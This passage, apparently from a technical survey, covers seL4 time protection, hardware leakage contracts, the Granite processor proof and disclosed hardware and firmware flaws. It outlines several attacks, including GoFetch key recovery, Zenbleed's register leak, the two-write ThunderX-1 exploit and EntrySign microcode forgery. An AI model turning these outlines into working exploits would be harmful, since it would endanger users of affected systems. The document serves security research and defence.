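| First-level data cache | 4,000 | closed | 2,000 | closed |
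| First-level instruction cache | 300 | closed | 2,500 | closed |
| TLB | 2,300 | closed | 600 | closed |
| Branch destinations | 1,500 | closed | 7.5 | closed |
| Branch history | 1,000 | closed | 1,000 | closed |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50 | – | – |

The team traced the remaining x86 leak mainly to the data prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need and loads it early. No instruction resets its record of past accesses. Switching it off reduced the leak from 50 to 6.4 thousandths of a bit. The rest probably came from the instruction prefetcher, which the team could not switch off.

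The x86 machine also had no usable instruction for flushing only the first-level caches, so the kernel had to replace their contents by reading a large block of data and making a long series of jumps. This took 26 microseconds, compared with about 1 for a proper instruction, and relied on guesses about undocumented hardware.

The Arm results look better, but they come from an old design, the Cortex-A9. The same group had already found that newer Arm cores contain state that no instruction can clear, which leaves large leaks.

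Time protection added fairly little overhead. A switch took about 30 microseconds on either processor, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn, whereas flushing every cache would have taken 3% to 4%. Programs also slow down because they get only part of the cache. In standard benchmarks that used half the colours, the total slowdown averaged 3.4% on x86 and 1.1% on Arm, with worst cases of 11% and 7%.

### A theorem about time without a model of timing

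*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) proposed moving from these measurements to a proof, for hardware that meets a stricter contract with software. Sison and colleagues formally defined time protection in early 2023. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), Buckley, Sison and colleagues then worked out how to connect it to seL4's existing proofs.

A spy's timings depend on the state of the hardware it uses, so if that state contains no secrets while the spy is running, neither do the timings. The proof therefore never calculates how long an operation takes. The property is another form of noninterference, in which the running domain's view also includes the processor core's internal state, the domain's own part of the outer caches and the exact time.

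Buckley and colleagues left seL4's specification almost unchanged and put the hardware in a separate model beside it. This model contains state that the kernel can flush, state that it can partition, and a clock. The link between the two models is a set of touched addresses, which contains every address that the kernel might access during a given step. The set can be too large. For example, it can include a whole table when the kernel reads only one entry. Apart from shared kernel data, the proof requires that

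addresses accessed ⊆ touched addresses ⊆ the running domain's partition.

Suppose the set is {1, 2}. A processor might read address 1 and then 2, or 2 and then 1, or the same address several times. The proof covers every such sequence and lets each read change the flushable state in any way at all. It needs no details of caches or predictors, because it deals with every place where a secret could end up:

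| Where a secret could go | Why another domain can't see it |
|---|---|
| Caches and predictors inside the core | the kernel flushes them before the switch ends |
| The running domain's part of the outer caches | other domains use different parts |
| Parts of the outer caches used by shared kernel data | the kernel flushes these parts |
| The time at which the switch ends | the kernel pads the switch to a fixed time |

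This also solves the problem that refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality. seL4's original proof avoided the problem by removing every visible choice from the specification, which is impossible for a cache whose behaviour the manufacturer does not specify. But if the specification stays within a set of addresses, and the C code touches only addresses that the specification touches, then the C code also stays within that set.

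The main theorem, which the team proved in Isabelle/HOL, says roughly this:

If a kernel satisfies confidentiality in a model without timing, touches only the running domain's partition, and flushes and pads correctly at every switch, it also satisfies confidentiality in a model that includes caches and a clock.

The theorem applies to any kernel that meets these conditions, but it assumes that the processor decides which accesses to make, and in what order, based only on state that the running domain is allowed to observe. A prefetcher that retains information about another domain's accesses after a flush violates this assumption, so the theorem's guarantee would not hold on the x86 machine in the 2019 tests.

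### Why loading data is no substitute for flushing it

The 2019 design read all of the kernel's remaining shared data into the cache at every switch, which was supposed to leave the cache in the same state each time. When Buckley and colleagues tried to formalise this step, they found that the cache's state could still differ from one switch to the next.

If a cache set has room for four lines and the kernel reads five that belong there, the processor must discard one. If it picks pseudo-randomly, the choice depends on the state of its random-number generator, which earlier programs may have influenced. Reading the lines again doesn't help, because each read can push out another line. The team concluded that ordinary reads cannot reliably put a cache in a known state unless one knows exactly how it chooses what to discard.

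Manufacturers rarely publish this. Sison argues that asking them for an accurate model of every cache would be far more intrusive than asking for a flush instruction. The seL4 team found a way to avoid the problem for now, because the kernel can divide nearly all the shared data between domains. The only shared data left is a link to the next domain in the schedule, which is not secret and which the kernel always reads in the same way.

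### A processor with a flush instruction

RISC-V is an open architecture, so researchers could add the missing instruction themselves. They called it `fence.t` and built it into CVA6, an open-source 64-bit core. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) describes an early version and shows that marking cache lines as empty was not enough to stop leaks.

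*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared three designs. Without protection, the first-level data cache leaked about 1.6 bits per attempt. The simplest design flushed the caches, TLBs and branch predictors, but still leaked about a hundredth of a bit. Part of this leak came from the circuit that selected cache lines to replace and the circuits that ordered memory requests.

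The next design cleared those circuits too, but a leak of about a quarter of a bit sometimes reappeared. The reset signal reached different parts of the core at different times, so information could flow from a part that had not yet been reset into one that already had.

The third design, microreset, instead resets every storage element in the core except those on a short list, such as the registers that programs use. Designers therefore don't have to think of every component that might leak. Microreset closed every channel the team tested.

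`fence.t` also does the padding. Without padding, the time taken to write back modified data leaked almost 8 bits per switch, the most the test could detect. The instruction would therefore have made the leak worse if it didn't pad. The team measured a worst case of 21,755 cycles, nearly all spent writing data back, and set the padding to 22,000.

This added fewer than 21,000 cycles per switch. At 1 GHz and 1,000 switches per second, that slows the system by about 2.1%. The slowdown is about 0.3% with a cache that writes data to memory immediately and so has nothing to write back. The changes increased the core's area by 0.4%.

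Karlsson, of KTH in Stockholm, tested the instruction with a minimal kernel and found the overhead acceptable for hard real-time systems, which must never miss a deadline. *fence.t.s* (2024) adapts the instruction to OpenC910, an industrial core that executes instructions out of order.

Cheshire, a RISC-V platform built around CVA6, also has a last-level cache that the operating system can partition directly. The partitions can differ in size, and the kernel can flush one without affecting the others. Colouring divides a cache into a fixed number of equal parts, which often wastes memory.

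### Where the seL4 proof stood in 2026

By September 2026 the team had the definition, the conditional theorem and a working version of seL4 for RISC-V, but no complete proof that seL4 meets the theorem's conditions. The hard part is showing that the kernel accesses only the running domain's partition. Colouring restricts programs, but the kernel runs in privileged mode and can access any address.

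The original plan was for seL4's specification to record each address as the kernel accessed it. But then even a read would change the model's state, and many existing proofs rely on reads leaving that state unchanged. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, counted more than 685 broken steps in the proofs about the specification alone, excluding those the team had already repaired.

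The team now fixes each domain's set of addresses in advance. Its proof that the kernel's references to its own objects never point outside that set was still in progress for the abstract specification. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, developed a method for extending the result to the C code and demonstrated it on a small part of the kernel.

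Even a finished proof would at first cover only domains that never communicate, but most useful systems need to pass data between domains. Suppose one domain may send data to another but must learn nothing in return. If they share memory, the receiver's reads change the cache's contents, and the sender can detect this. *A Usable System Model for Time Protection* (Sethu, 2025) examined several solutions. Copying the data between separate buffers at each switch closed the channel, but Sison puts the overhead at 19% to 34% per page. Reserving colours for shared memory wastes space because typical Arm boards have only 16. The team was instead working on using Cheshire's partitionable cache, whose flush still needed padding.

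### Several cores and ordinary chips

The theorem assumes a single core that runs one program at a time. Many processors can run two programs on one core simultaneously, which makes flushing useless because both programs share the same caches and predictors while they run. The operating system has to turn this feature off or let only programs from the same domain share a core.

Separate cores still share the connection to memory. If a Trojan on one core uses more of its bandwidth, a spy on another core gets less. The mainstream processors of 2019 could not divide this bandwidth strictly, and Intel's control was only approximate. Full isolation therefore requires every core to run the same domain at the same time, which wastes capacity whenever that domain can't use them all. Cloud providers could settle for preventing accidental leaks, because their customers' programs can already send data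 over the internet. The 2019 team knew of no attack that exploited accidental leaks through bandwidth alone.

Time protection also cannot help a program that reveals a secret through its own running time, which still requires constant-time code.

The main obstacle on ordinary chips is still the missing flush instructions. Sison adds that none of the x86 and Arm platforms the group tested had hardware padding. seL4 can reduce leaks on such chips, but the theorem's assumptions do not hold there. On CVA6, the evidence that `fence.t` clears everything comes from measurements and from how microreset works, not from a proof about the circuit. This matters because the two earlier designs were also meant to clear the core, and only testing revealed what each had missed.

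## What would a processor have to promise about timing, and can the promise be proved?

Constant-time code and operating-system time protection both depend on assumptions about what a processor reveals through its timing. The instruction set architecture (ISA) doesn't support any such assumption, so researchers have developed leakage contracts, which list what a processor may reveal. Tests of commercial chips have found many violations of such contracts, but in 2026 researchers proved that a small pipelined processor satisfies one.

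### Why the ISA is not enough

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives several short programs that are safe on some processors and not on others. One multiplies a public number by a secret. Some processors always take the same time to multiply, while others finish early if either number is zero.

Another program reads memory at a secret address and then at an address the attacker chooses. On a simple chip without a cache, the running time may be the same for every secret. On a chip with a cache, the second read is fast if both addresses are in the same cache line. By trying different addresses, the attacker can learn which line contains the secret address. If lines are 32 bytes long, this reveals all but the last five bits of the address.

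All these chips can implement the ISA correctly. To know which programs are safe, a programmer would need details of the microarchitecture that manufacturers don't publish. Even with those details, a proof about this year's chip might not hold for next year's, because designers are free to add any optimisation that gives the right results.

Better hardware alone can't prevent timing leaks. A program that waits one second if a secret bit is 1 and 100 seconds if it is 0 will leak the bit on any reasonable processor. Software and hardware must both help prevent leaks, and a contract sets out what each must do.

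### What a leakage contract is

Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, introduced a formal framework for such contracts. A contract lists what each instruction may reveal. This is a typical one for constant-time programming:

| Instruction | May reveal | Must not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | whether the program jumps | anything else about the values compared |
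| Load | the address | the value loaded |
| Store | the address | the value stored |
| Add | nothing | either number |
| Multiply | whether either number is zero | anything else about the numbers |

Writing down the middle column for each instruction that a program executes produces its leakage trace. Let p be the program and its public data, and let s and t be two possible secrets. Write leak(n, p, s) for the trace after n instructions and obs(m, p, s) for what an attacker observes during m clock cycles. Both runs start with the same contents in the caches and predictors. The processor satisfies the contract if, for all p, s and t,

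(∀n. leak(n, p, s) = leak(n, p, t)) ⇒ (∀m. obs(m, p, s) = obs(m, p, t)).

If the contract's leakage is the same for two secrets at every step, the attacker's observations must be the same for both in every cycle. *Granite* calls this kind of property contractual noninterference. Its basic definition is slightly weaker, since it covers only programs whose leakage is the same for all possible secrets.

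Programmers are responsible for making the left side of the formula true, and chip designers for making the implication true. If both hold, the attacker learns nothing about the secret, and programmers never have to think about caches or predictors.

Suppose a multiplier takes one cycle if either number is zero and eight cycles otherwise, and a program multiplies a secret by 7:

| Secrets | Leakage under the contract | Cycles | Result |
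|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | "no zero" both times | 8 and 8 | no leak |
| 0 and 5 | "zero", then "no zero" | 1 and 8 | a leak the contract allows, so the program is at fault |

Suppose a designer adds another shortcut, so that multiplying by 1 also takes one cycle. The processor then violates the contract, because the secrets 1 and 5 both produce "no zero" but take one and eight cycles respectively.

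The designer could avoid this by writing a contract that lets multiplication reveal both numbers completely. The processor would satisfy it, but programmers could no longer multiply secrets safely. In general, a contract that allows less leakage is more useful to programmers and harder for designers to satisfy.

Speculation creates the same trade-off. The contract in the table allows leaks only from instructions that the program actually executes, so a processor vulnerable to Spectre violates it. A weaker contract also allows leaks from wrongly predicted paths. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that a simplified out-of-order processor satisfies this weaker contract, but programmers then have to write speculatively constant-time code. They also studied several proposed hardware defences, which protect data that the processor reads only because of a wrong prediction, but not secrets that the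 program has already read legitimately. Cryptographic code on such processors would still need its own protection.

### How commercial processors break the usual rules

Gu and Shacham measured variable-time multiplication on the Arm Cortex-A53, and it also appeared on half the cores of a phone with a Qualcomm Snapdragon 855. They point out that Intel and AMD had never guaranteed constant-time multiplication. Nobody can test every input, because there are 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers.

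In other cases, a processor leaks data that the program never used in an unsafe way. Chen, Wang and colleagues showed in *GoFetch* (2024) that some Apple processors do this when they prefetch data. An ordinary prefetcher predicts from the addresses a program has already read, but Apple's also examines the data. If a value in memory looks like an address, the prefetcher may read from that address, which leaves a trace in the cache. This violates the contract, which allows loads to reveal addresses but not values.

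To steal a key, the attacker guesses a few of its bits and sends the victim an input that produces an address-like value only if the guess is right. The attacker then checks the cache to see whether the prefetcher followed that address, and moves on to the next bits. According to the *GoFetch* website, this recovered keys from constant-time versions of four algorithms on Apple's M1, including RSA and Kyber. The M2 and M3 have similar prefetchers. Intel's 13th-generation processors have one too, but it follows addresses in fewer situations, and these attacks did not work on it.

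Hertzbleed, which researchers disclosed in June 2022, exploits changes in clock frequency. Processors adjust their frequency to stay within limits on power and temperature, and their power use depends slightly on the data they process. For example, according to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, a program may run at a different frequency when it calculates 2022 + 23823 than when it calculates 2022 + 24436.

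The researchers used this to extract a full key over a network from constant-time code for SIKE, an encryption method. They chose messages that made the victim perform thousands of high-power or low-power operations, depending on a bit of the key. An unrelated mathematical attack has since broken SIKE, but the researchers later showed that Hertzbleed also affects other cryptographic methods, such as ECDSA signatures.

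Intel reported that all its processors were affected. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the problem with new microcode, and following Intel's guidelines for constant-time code does not prevent it. Turning off frequency boosting usually prevents the problem but makes the processor much slower.

A contract that counts clock cycles doesn't cover Hertzbleed. A program can take the same number of cycles for every secret but a different number of seconds, so a processor could satisfy the formula above and still leak.

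### What Arm, Intel and RISC-V guarantee

Processor vendors have begun to make limited promises about timing. Arm offers Data Independent Timing (DIT), which a program turns on by setting a flag. The time taken by loads and stores must then not depend on the values they transfer, and the time taken by a list of other instructions must not depend on the values in their registers. Intel has a similar Data Operand Independent Timing Mode (DOITM), and RISC-V has an extension called Zkt.

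| Promise | When it applies | What can still affect timing |
|---|---|---|
| Arm DIT | after setting a flag | addresses, most branches, all floating-point arithmetic |
| Intel DOITM | after setting a mode bit | addresses, constants written into instructions, how instructions are encoded, any instruction not on the list |
| RISC-V Zkt | always, on chips that support it | the same as for DOITM |

Proofs depend on the exact wording of a timing promise. Gu and Shacham noticed that Arm's promise covers only the registers an instruction uses. Read literally, it would let the time for adding two registers depend on the value in a third, unrelated register. They assumed that no chip does this.

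None of the three promises rules out leaks through speculation, so they are not yet complete contracts. According to Reineke, how to express them precisely as contracts is an open research question.

The modes can still help. Setting DIT turns off the data-dependent prefetcher on Apple's M3, and Intel's mode does the same on its 13th-generation processors. DIT does not turn off the prefetcher on the M1 and M2. A developer later found a hidden setting that does so on those chips, but as of April 2024 macOS did not support it.

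### Testing finished chips

Outsiders can't inspect the design of a commercial processor, but they can test whether the chip violates a contract. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, built a tool that does this automatically:

1. It generates a random program and many random inputs.
2. An emulator runs the program with each input and produces the leakage trace that the contract allows.
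3. The tool groups inputs that have identical traces.
4. It runs the program on the real chip and records which parts of the cache each input changes.
5. If two inputs in the same group change different parts, the chip has revealed something that the contract does not allow.

The tool compares traces only with other traces and cache changes only with other cache changes, so it needs no model of the chip's internal design. It repeats each measurement 50 times to reduce noise, and swaps the positions of the two inputs in the test sequence to check that the difference doesn't come from what ran before them.

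On an Intel Skylake processor, the tool took about five minutes on average to find the bounds-check form of Spectre. The researchers then changed the contract to allow the leaks they already knew about, so that only new ones would count as violations. The tool then found a new variant, in which the time taken by a division determines whether a later load starts before the processor discards it, so the cache leaks information about the numbers in the division. On a newer Intel processor, the tool found that transient stores can change the cache, although several proposed defences against Spectre assume that they can't.

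*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) extended Revizor to look for leaks between programs, kernels and virtual machines. The tests ran for 88 machine-days on six Intel and AMD processors and found four new leaks, with only two false alarms. One leak exposed a virtual machine's cached data to another virtual machine, and a second exposed values that the kernel had recently stored. AMD issued four vulnerability notices after receiving the team's report.

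Such tests cannot show that a chip has no leaks. In one of the original experiments, Revizor ran for up to 24 hours without finding a violation. When a reviewer repeated the experiment, the tool found one, a new variant of a known attack. The original version also tested only programs without loops, looked only at the first-level data cache and ignored differences that appeared just once.

### Proofs about hardware designs

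A proof can rule out every violation, but it requires the processor's design at register-transfer level (RTL). Academic researchers therefore work mostly on open-source RISC-V processors. The LeaVe tool has automatically verified three simple ones. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) describes another automatic method, which researchers have applied to a simple out-of-order processor.

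These tools assume that the processor computes the right results and check only whether it leaks. Reineke explains that this is legitimate because, for a processor that implements its ISA correctly, checking leakage on the hardware alone is equivalent to checking the full contract. But someone still has to prove that the processor implements its ISA correctly. The existing methods also can't handle processors as complex as commercial ones. The VeloCT tool can handle a larger out-of-order design, but it only identifies instructions that are safe to use on secrets, and its guarantee covers only programs that never branch or access memory.

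*Granite* (July 2026) describes a Rocq proof that covers correct results and leakage together for a processor. The processor runs a subset of RISC-V and has a four-stage pipeline, so it can work on several instructions at once. It predicts branches, handles interrupts and exchanges data with external devices. The theorem assumes an attacker who controls the processor's inputs and sees in every clock cycle whether the processor is ready to send or receive data.

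The theorem covers every program, whereas earlier projects such as Notary and Parfait proved confidentiality for specific programs on specific processors. It establishes that there is a function F such that, for all public inputs and all secrets,

observations = F(public inputs, leakage trace).

F does not receive the secrets, so they can affect the observations only through the leakage that the contract allows.

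### Choices that must not depend on secrets

An ISA deliberately leaves some behavior unspecified. For example, a processor may finish a few more instructions before it responds to an interrupt. If it responded immediately when a secret bit was 1 and waited when it was 0, it would follow the ISA and still leak the bit. But a contract that fixed exactly when the processor must respond would exclude many good designs.

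The Granite team solved this by adding two functions to the specification, the driver and the witness. The driver makes the choices that the specification leaves open, such as when the processor responds to an interrupt, and takes only public information as input. The witness can also take secrets as input, but it supplies only values that nobody is supposed to use, such as the signal on a data wire while the processor indicates that the wire holds no valid data.

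The theorem states that a suitable driver, witness and F exist. Readers don't have to check these functions, because a bad choice would only make the proof fail.

To construct the driver and F, the team used a shadow copy of the processor that never receives secret data and whose data memory starts filled with zeros. The shadow copy takes branch outcomes and the addresses of loads and stores from the leakage trace. For a multiplication, the trace records only whether either number is zero, so the shadow copy multiplies two dummy numbers consistent with that record. The team proved that the two processors always have the same timing. Since the shadow copy has no secrets, the real processor's timing can depend on them only through the trace.

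The proof also exposed a mistake in the contract. The team started with the usual constant-time rules, but could not complete the proof until they also allowed leaks from writes to two registers that control interrupts. One of these registers holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, so a secret stored there would affect which instructions run next. Conoly and colleagues had missed this in the description of RISC-V leakage that their compiler proof relies on. Their proof stopped at machine code, so they did not have to check the description against a processor.

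### From Salsa20 to the circuit description

The Granite team combined the processor proof with its verified checker for constant-time binaries. The checker labels each register and each byte of memory as public or secret. It accepted a compiled version of the Salsa20 cipher with all of data memory, including the key and the message, treated as secret.

The result is a single theorem in Rocq that what an attacker sees in each cycle while the processor runs this binary does not depend on the initial contents of data memory. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the checker examined its output. The contract is also no longer part of the trusted computing base (TCB), because the software proof shows that Salsa20 meets the contract's requirements and the hardware proof shows that meeting them is enough to ensure secrecy. However, the theorem covers only secrecy, so it would also hold for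 a constant-time program that implemented Salsa20 incorrectly.

For the processor theorem alone, readers have to trust the contract, which is about 700 lines long. Both theorems also rely on the following:

- the definition of what the attacker can observe
- the models of memory and the outside world
- Rocq's proof checker
- about 200 lines of code that translate the design into SystemVerilog, a standard hardware language

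The memory model makes the substantial assumption that the time of a memory access can depend on addresses but not on stored values. A prefetcher like Apple's would violate it, and the team has not verified any real cache or memory system.

The processor is also much simpler than the ones in phones and laptops. It supports only a small set of instructions, runs one thread at a time and cannot modify its own program. It fetches and decodes instructions on a predicted path, but executes them only after confirming the prediction. This prevents the transient loads that Spectre uses, so the theorem does not show that a faster processor could perform such loads safely.

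The team took less than a day to add branch prediction and adapt the proof, and the contract stayed the same because the predictor learns only from public information. Adding interrupts required changing both the contract and the proof.

The theorem does not cover power use, physical attacks or timing differences within a clock cycle, so it offers no protection against an attack like Hertzbleed if a manufacturer builds the design with a variable clock. The team has confirmed that standard tools can turn the design into a circuit for a reprogrammable chip, but has not yet tested that circuit as part of a complete system.

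## What can go wrong in processor designs, microcode and firmware?

The commercial processors in phones, laptops and servers are far more complicated than the one the Granite team verified, and manufacturers keep most of their designs secret. Design errors have made some processors calculate wrongly or mix up data from different programs. Manufacturers also put their own software beneath the operating system, and attackers who find a flaw in it can often take over the operating system and everything that runs on it.

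### What runs beneath the kernel

A kernel on an ordinary PC has at least four other kinds of code beneath or beside it:

| Layer | What it does | Access to the kernel's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode | carries out complicated instructions as a series of simpler steps | complete, since it executes the kernel's own instructions |
| Boot firmware (BIOS or UEFI) | starts the hardware and loads the operating system | complete until the kernel starts, so it can alter the kernel first |
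| System management mode (SMM) | interrupts an x86 processor for jobs such as power management | complete, at any time |
| Management processors, such as Intel's Management Engine | run separate software for security and remote administration | broad, through direct memory access (DMA) |

Other architectures have equivalents. On many Arm chips, firmware in a protected "Secure world" can reach all of memory, and on RISC-V, the firmware beneath seL4 runs in the more privileged machine mode.

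A kernel proof assumes that all this code leaves the kernel's memory alone and that the processor executes instructions correctly. An attacker who controls any of these layers can violate those assumptions. All three of seL4's theorems depend on them, so none of the theorems then applies to the machine.

### The Pentium division error

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, sometimes divided incorrectly. The engineer Tim Coe found the best-known example:

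4195835 − (4195835 / 3145727) × 3145727

Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, multiplying the quotient by 3,145,727 and subtracting the result from 4,195,835 should give 0. A flawed Pentium gave 256 because it calculated the quotient as 1.33373907 instead of 1.33382045. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* notes that 256 looks like a big error but is small compared with the input. It is about 0.006% of 4,195,835.

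*Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes how hard it was to trace wrong results to the processor. Nicely was counting prime numbers in June 1994 when one of his totals disagreed with a published value. He found that his compiler produced wrong code with certain optimisations, and worked around that. In October he found another error, in the value of 1/824633702441, and suspected the compiler again. He needed nearly three weeks to rule out the compiler, the programming language and the motherboard. Intel had already found the problem in its own tests that spring or summer.

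The Pentium worked out quotients in base 4, one digit at a time. It looked up each digit in a table, using the first few bits of the divisor d and of the partial remainder p, which is the amount still to be divided. The digits could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits let the processor correct an earlier digit that was slightly too large, much as 30 − 1 makes 29. After choosing a digit q, it calculated the next remainder:

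next p = 4 × (p − q × d)

This works only if p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3. Suppose d is 1 and p is 2.5. The right digit is 2, and the next remainder is 4 × (2.5 − 2) = 2, which is within the limits. If the table gives 0 instead, the next remainder is 4 × 2.5 = 10, and no later digit can bring it back within the limits.

*Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reports the contents of the Pentium's 2,048-entry division lookup table, read from the chip's transistors under a microscope. Sixteen entries held 0 where they should have held 2. Five of them could cause errors, and the other 11 had no effect.

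Intel said that a script had left out five entries while transferring the Pentium's lookup table to the chip's design, but the microscope evidence points to a mathematical mistake. To save time, the processor added up only the top bits of the remainder before each lookup, so it could read one row too low. Intel's engineers had to move some boundaries in the table down to allow for this, but they also moved the upper edge of the region of 2s, which should have stayed where it was. Robert Colwell, an architect of the later Pentium Pro, said instead that engineers shrank the table because of a faulty proof. His account is doubtful because he also said that the Pentium inherited its table from the 486, which didn't have one.

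Only about one in 9 billion random divisions on the Pentium went wrong. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing processor, suggested one every few days. The fault was in the circuit and the Pentium's microcode was in permanent memory, so Intel could not send out a correction. It replaced the chips, at a cost of $475 million. The Pentium Pro of 1995 had microcode that could be updated. Intel had added this feature for debugging, but after the division bug it saw that updates could also be used for repairs.

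Formal verification of arithmetic circuits has been a focus at Intel ever since, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). The main technique is symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on symbols such as a and b instead of particular numbers, so that one run covers many inputs. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe using it as the primary check on the Core i7's execution cluster, which carries out every micro-operation. They dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster entirely. Their proofs do not cover the rest of the processor.

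### Zenbleed

Zenbleed affects AMD's Zen 2 processors. Ormandy, in *Zenbleed*, traces it to the way these chips undo a wrong guess. Programs use wide vector registers for jobs such as copying text, and the processor keeps the contents in a pool of storage that all programs on a core share. An instruction called `vzeroupper` clears the upper part of these registers. To save work, the processor doesn't write any zeros. It sets a flag that means "zero" and returns the storage to the pool. The attack goes as follows:

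1. The processor mispredicts a branch in the attacker's program and transiently executes `vzeroupper`, which frees the storage.
2. Another program's data goes into that storage.
3. The processor notices the wrong guess and removes the flag, as if the old contents were still there.
4. The attacker reads the register and gets the other program's data.

The attack leaked about 30 kb per second from each core, enough to capture passwords as people logged in. It needed no special privileges and worked between virtual machines.

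Unlike Spectre, Zenbleed puts a wrong value into a register. The Xen project (2023), which makes software for running virtual machines, described this as microarchitectural state becoming architectural. The processor therefore violates its instruction set architecture (ISA), so proofs of functional correctness, as well as proofs of confidentiality, rely on a false assumption.

Ormandy found the bug by running random programs twice, the second time with added fences, which make the processor work closer to one step at a time. Both runs should give the same results, so any difference suggested a hardware fault. AMD fixed the bug with new microcode. Users who can't install it can set a control bit instead, though this may slow the processor.

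### Unprotected settings in a server chip

A design error outside the processor cores can be just as serious. Arm's TrustZone divides a chip into a Secure world for sensitive software and a Non-Secure world for everything else. On the ThunderX-1, a 48-core server chip now sold by Marvell, a controller allows or rejects each memory request by checking it against four configurable regions.

Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues (2026) found in *Sockeye* that Non-Secure software can change the memory regions. An attacker needs only two writes, one to open a region to the Non-Secure world and another to overwrite Secure memory inside it. If a verified kernel were running in the Secure world, the attacker could replace its code. Marvell confirmed the flaw, which also affects its current OCTEON processors, and issued a fix for those.

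### Forged microcode

Processors check a digital signature before they accept new microcode. Google researchers found a way to forge AMD's signatures, a vulnerability they called EntrySign. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation.

A signature normally covers a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find two files with the same fingerprint. AMD instead used CMAC, a function that gives no such protection against someone who knows its key. Every processor must contain the key to check updates, so one leaked key compromises all the chips that share it. The researchers found that AMD had used an example key from a US government standard in every generation from Zen 1 to at least Zen 4. This let them create a signing key with the same fingerprint as AMD's own and sign any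 microcode with it.

An attacker needs administrator rights to load the forged microcode, but can then change what instructions do. In a demonstration, the researchers made the random-number instruction always return 4. A verified program that used this instruction to generate encryption keys could produce keys that anyone can guess.

AMD's fix introduced a secure hash function. Google made an exception to its usual policy and delayed disclosure until 131 days after it had reported the flaw, because the fix had to pass through so many companies. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists generations from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and warns that an operating-system update is not enough, because the computer's manufacturer also has to supply new boot firmware. A machine without that firmware cannot load microcode in the new format, so an updated operating system falls back to the last compatible version,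 from October 2025. The machine would then also miss later microcode fixes for other flaws.

Few people can check microcode for errors. Borrello, Easdon and colleagues (2023) point out in *CustomProcessingUnit* that manufacturers keep the details confidential, which prevents independent audits. Even Red Hat, which distributes the vendor files, says in *CVE-2024-36347* that it has little or no visibility into them. Engineers with access to a design can check more. *Microcode Verification* describes using a formal model of the underlying processor to prove properties of microcode routines.

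### Sinkclose, the Management Engine and LogoFAIL

The Sinkclose flaw, which the security company IOActive presented in August 2024, let a kernel run its own code in System Management Mode (SMM) on almost all recent AMD processors. The kernel normally can't access the memory that holds SMM code, but it could change a setting that made this code read its data from a device instead of the protected memory. An attacker could use this to make the SMM code jump to instructions outside the protected memory. AMD released microcode and firmware updates, but not for some of its older chips.

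In November 2017, Intel announced flaws in its Management Engine in advisory SA-00086. They affected the sixth to eighth generations of its Core processors and several server and low-power lines. Researchers at Positive Technologies, a security company, had found a buffer overflow in code that the engine runs as it starts. By putting a specially made file in the engine's section of the flash chip, they could run unsigned code on the engine. Computer manufacturers distributed corrected firmware, but someone able to rewrite the flash chip directly could restore the old version.

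LogoFAIL, which the company Binarly disclosed in December 2023, is a group of flaws in the image parsers that PC firmware uses to display a logo at startup. The flaws affected firmware from the three main suppliers, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix. On many models, an attacker with administrator rights could replace the logo with a malformed image that made the firmware run the attacker's code at the next startup. Secure Boot, which checks the operating system's signature, did not prevent this because nothing checked the image. Each manufacturer had to release new firmware for its own models.

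A verified kernel can make some of these attacks harder. EntrySign and Sinkclose both require kernel-level privileges, which seL4 does not give to ordinary programs. Zenbleed does not require them. In principle, LogoFAIL does not require them either on a PC with vulnerable firmware, because seL4 systems run disk drivers and file systems as ordinary programs. An attacker who took over one that could write to the boot disk could plant the malicious logo image without violating any of seL4's theorems, and the attacker's code would run before the kernel the next time the machine started.

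### Checking a platform against its manual

Even a chip without design errors is secure only if firmware sets it up correctly, and the setup instructions are spread over manuals of several thousand pages. Sockeye, the tool that exposed the ThunderX-1 flaw, helps people check such configurations without access to the chip's design. Users translate the relevant parts of the manual into a formal language, then add the settings the software will use and the property they want, such as "Non-Secure software cannot change Secure memory".

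Sockeye first looks for an attack of a few steps. An automatic solver searches for requests and values that make the property fail. On the full ThunderX-1 model, it found the two writes in 1.2 seconds.

Failing to find a short attack does not rule out a longer one, so the next stage is a proof by induction. For a corrected ThunderX-1, the user states that every region is switched off, reserved for the Secure world or clear of the protected memory. The solver then checks three things:

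- This is true after the software has set up the chip.
- If it is true before any single step, it is still true afterwards.
- Whenever it is true, no step by Non-Secure software can change the protected memory.

Together these cover any number of steps.

Fiedler and colleagues modelled eight platforms. They rediscovered two known hardware flaws, including Sinkclose, and found a new one. They also completed four proofs on three platforms. One proof shows that a correctly configured compression engine on the ThunderX-1 cannot modify unrelated data. The new flaw is on the same chip but does not contradict this proof, because it concerns a different part and property.

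Researchers found that the network adapter on the AST2600, a chip used to manage many servers remotely, always counts as Secure. Non-Secure software that is allowed to program the adapter can therefore use it to read and write Secure memory. The researchers tested a configuration that prevents this, but it requires the adapter's driver to run in the Secure world.

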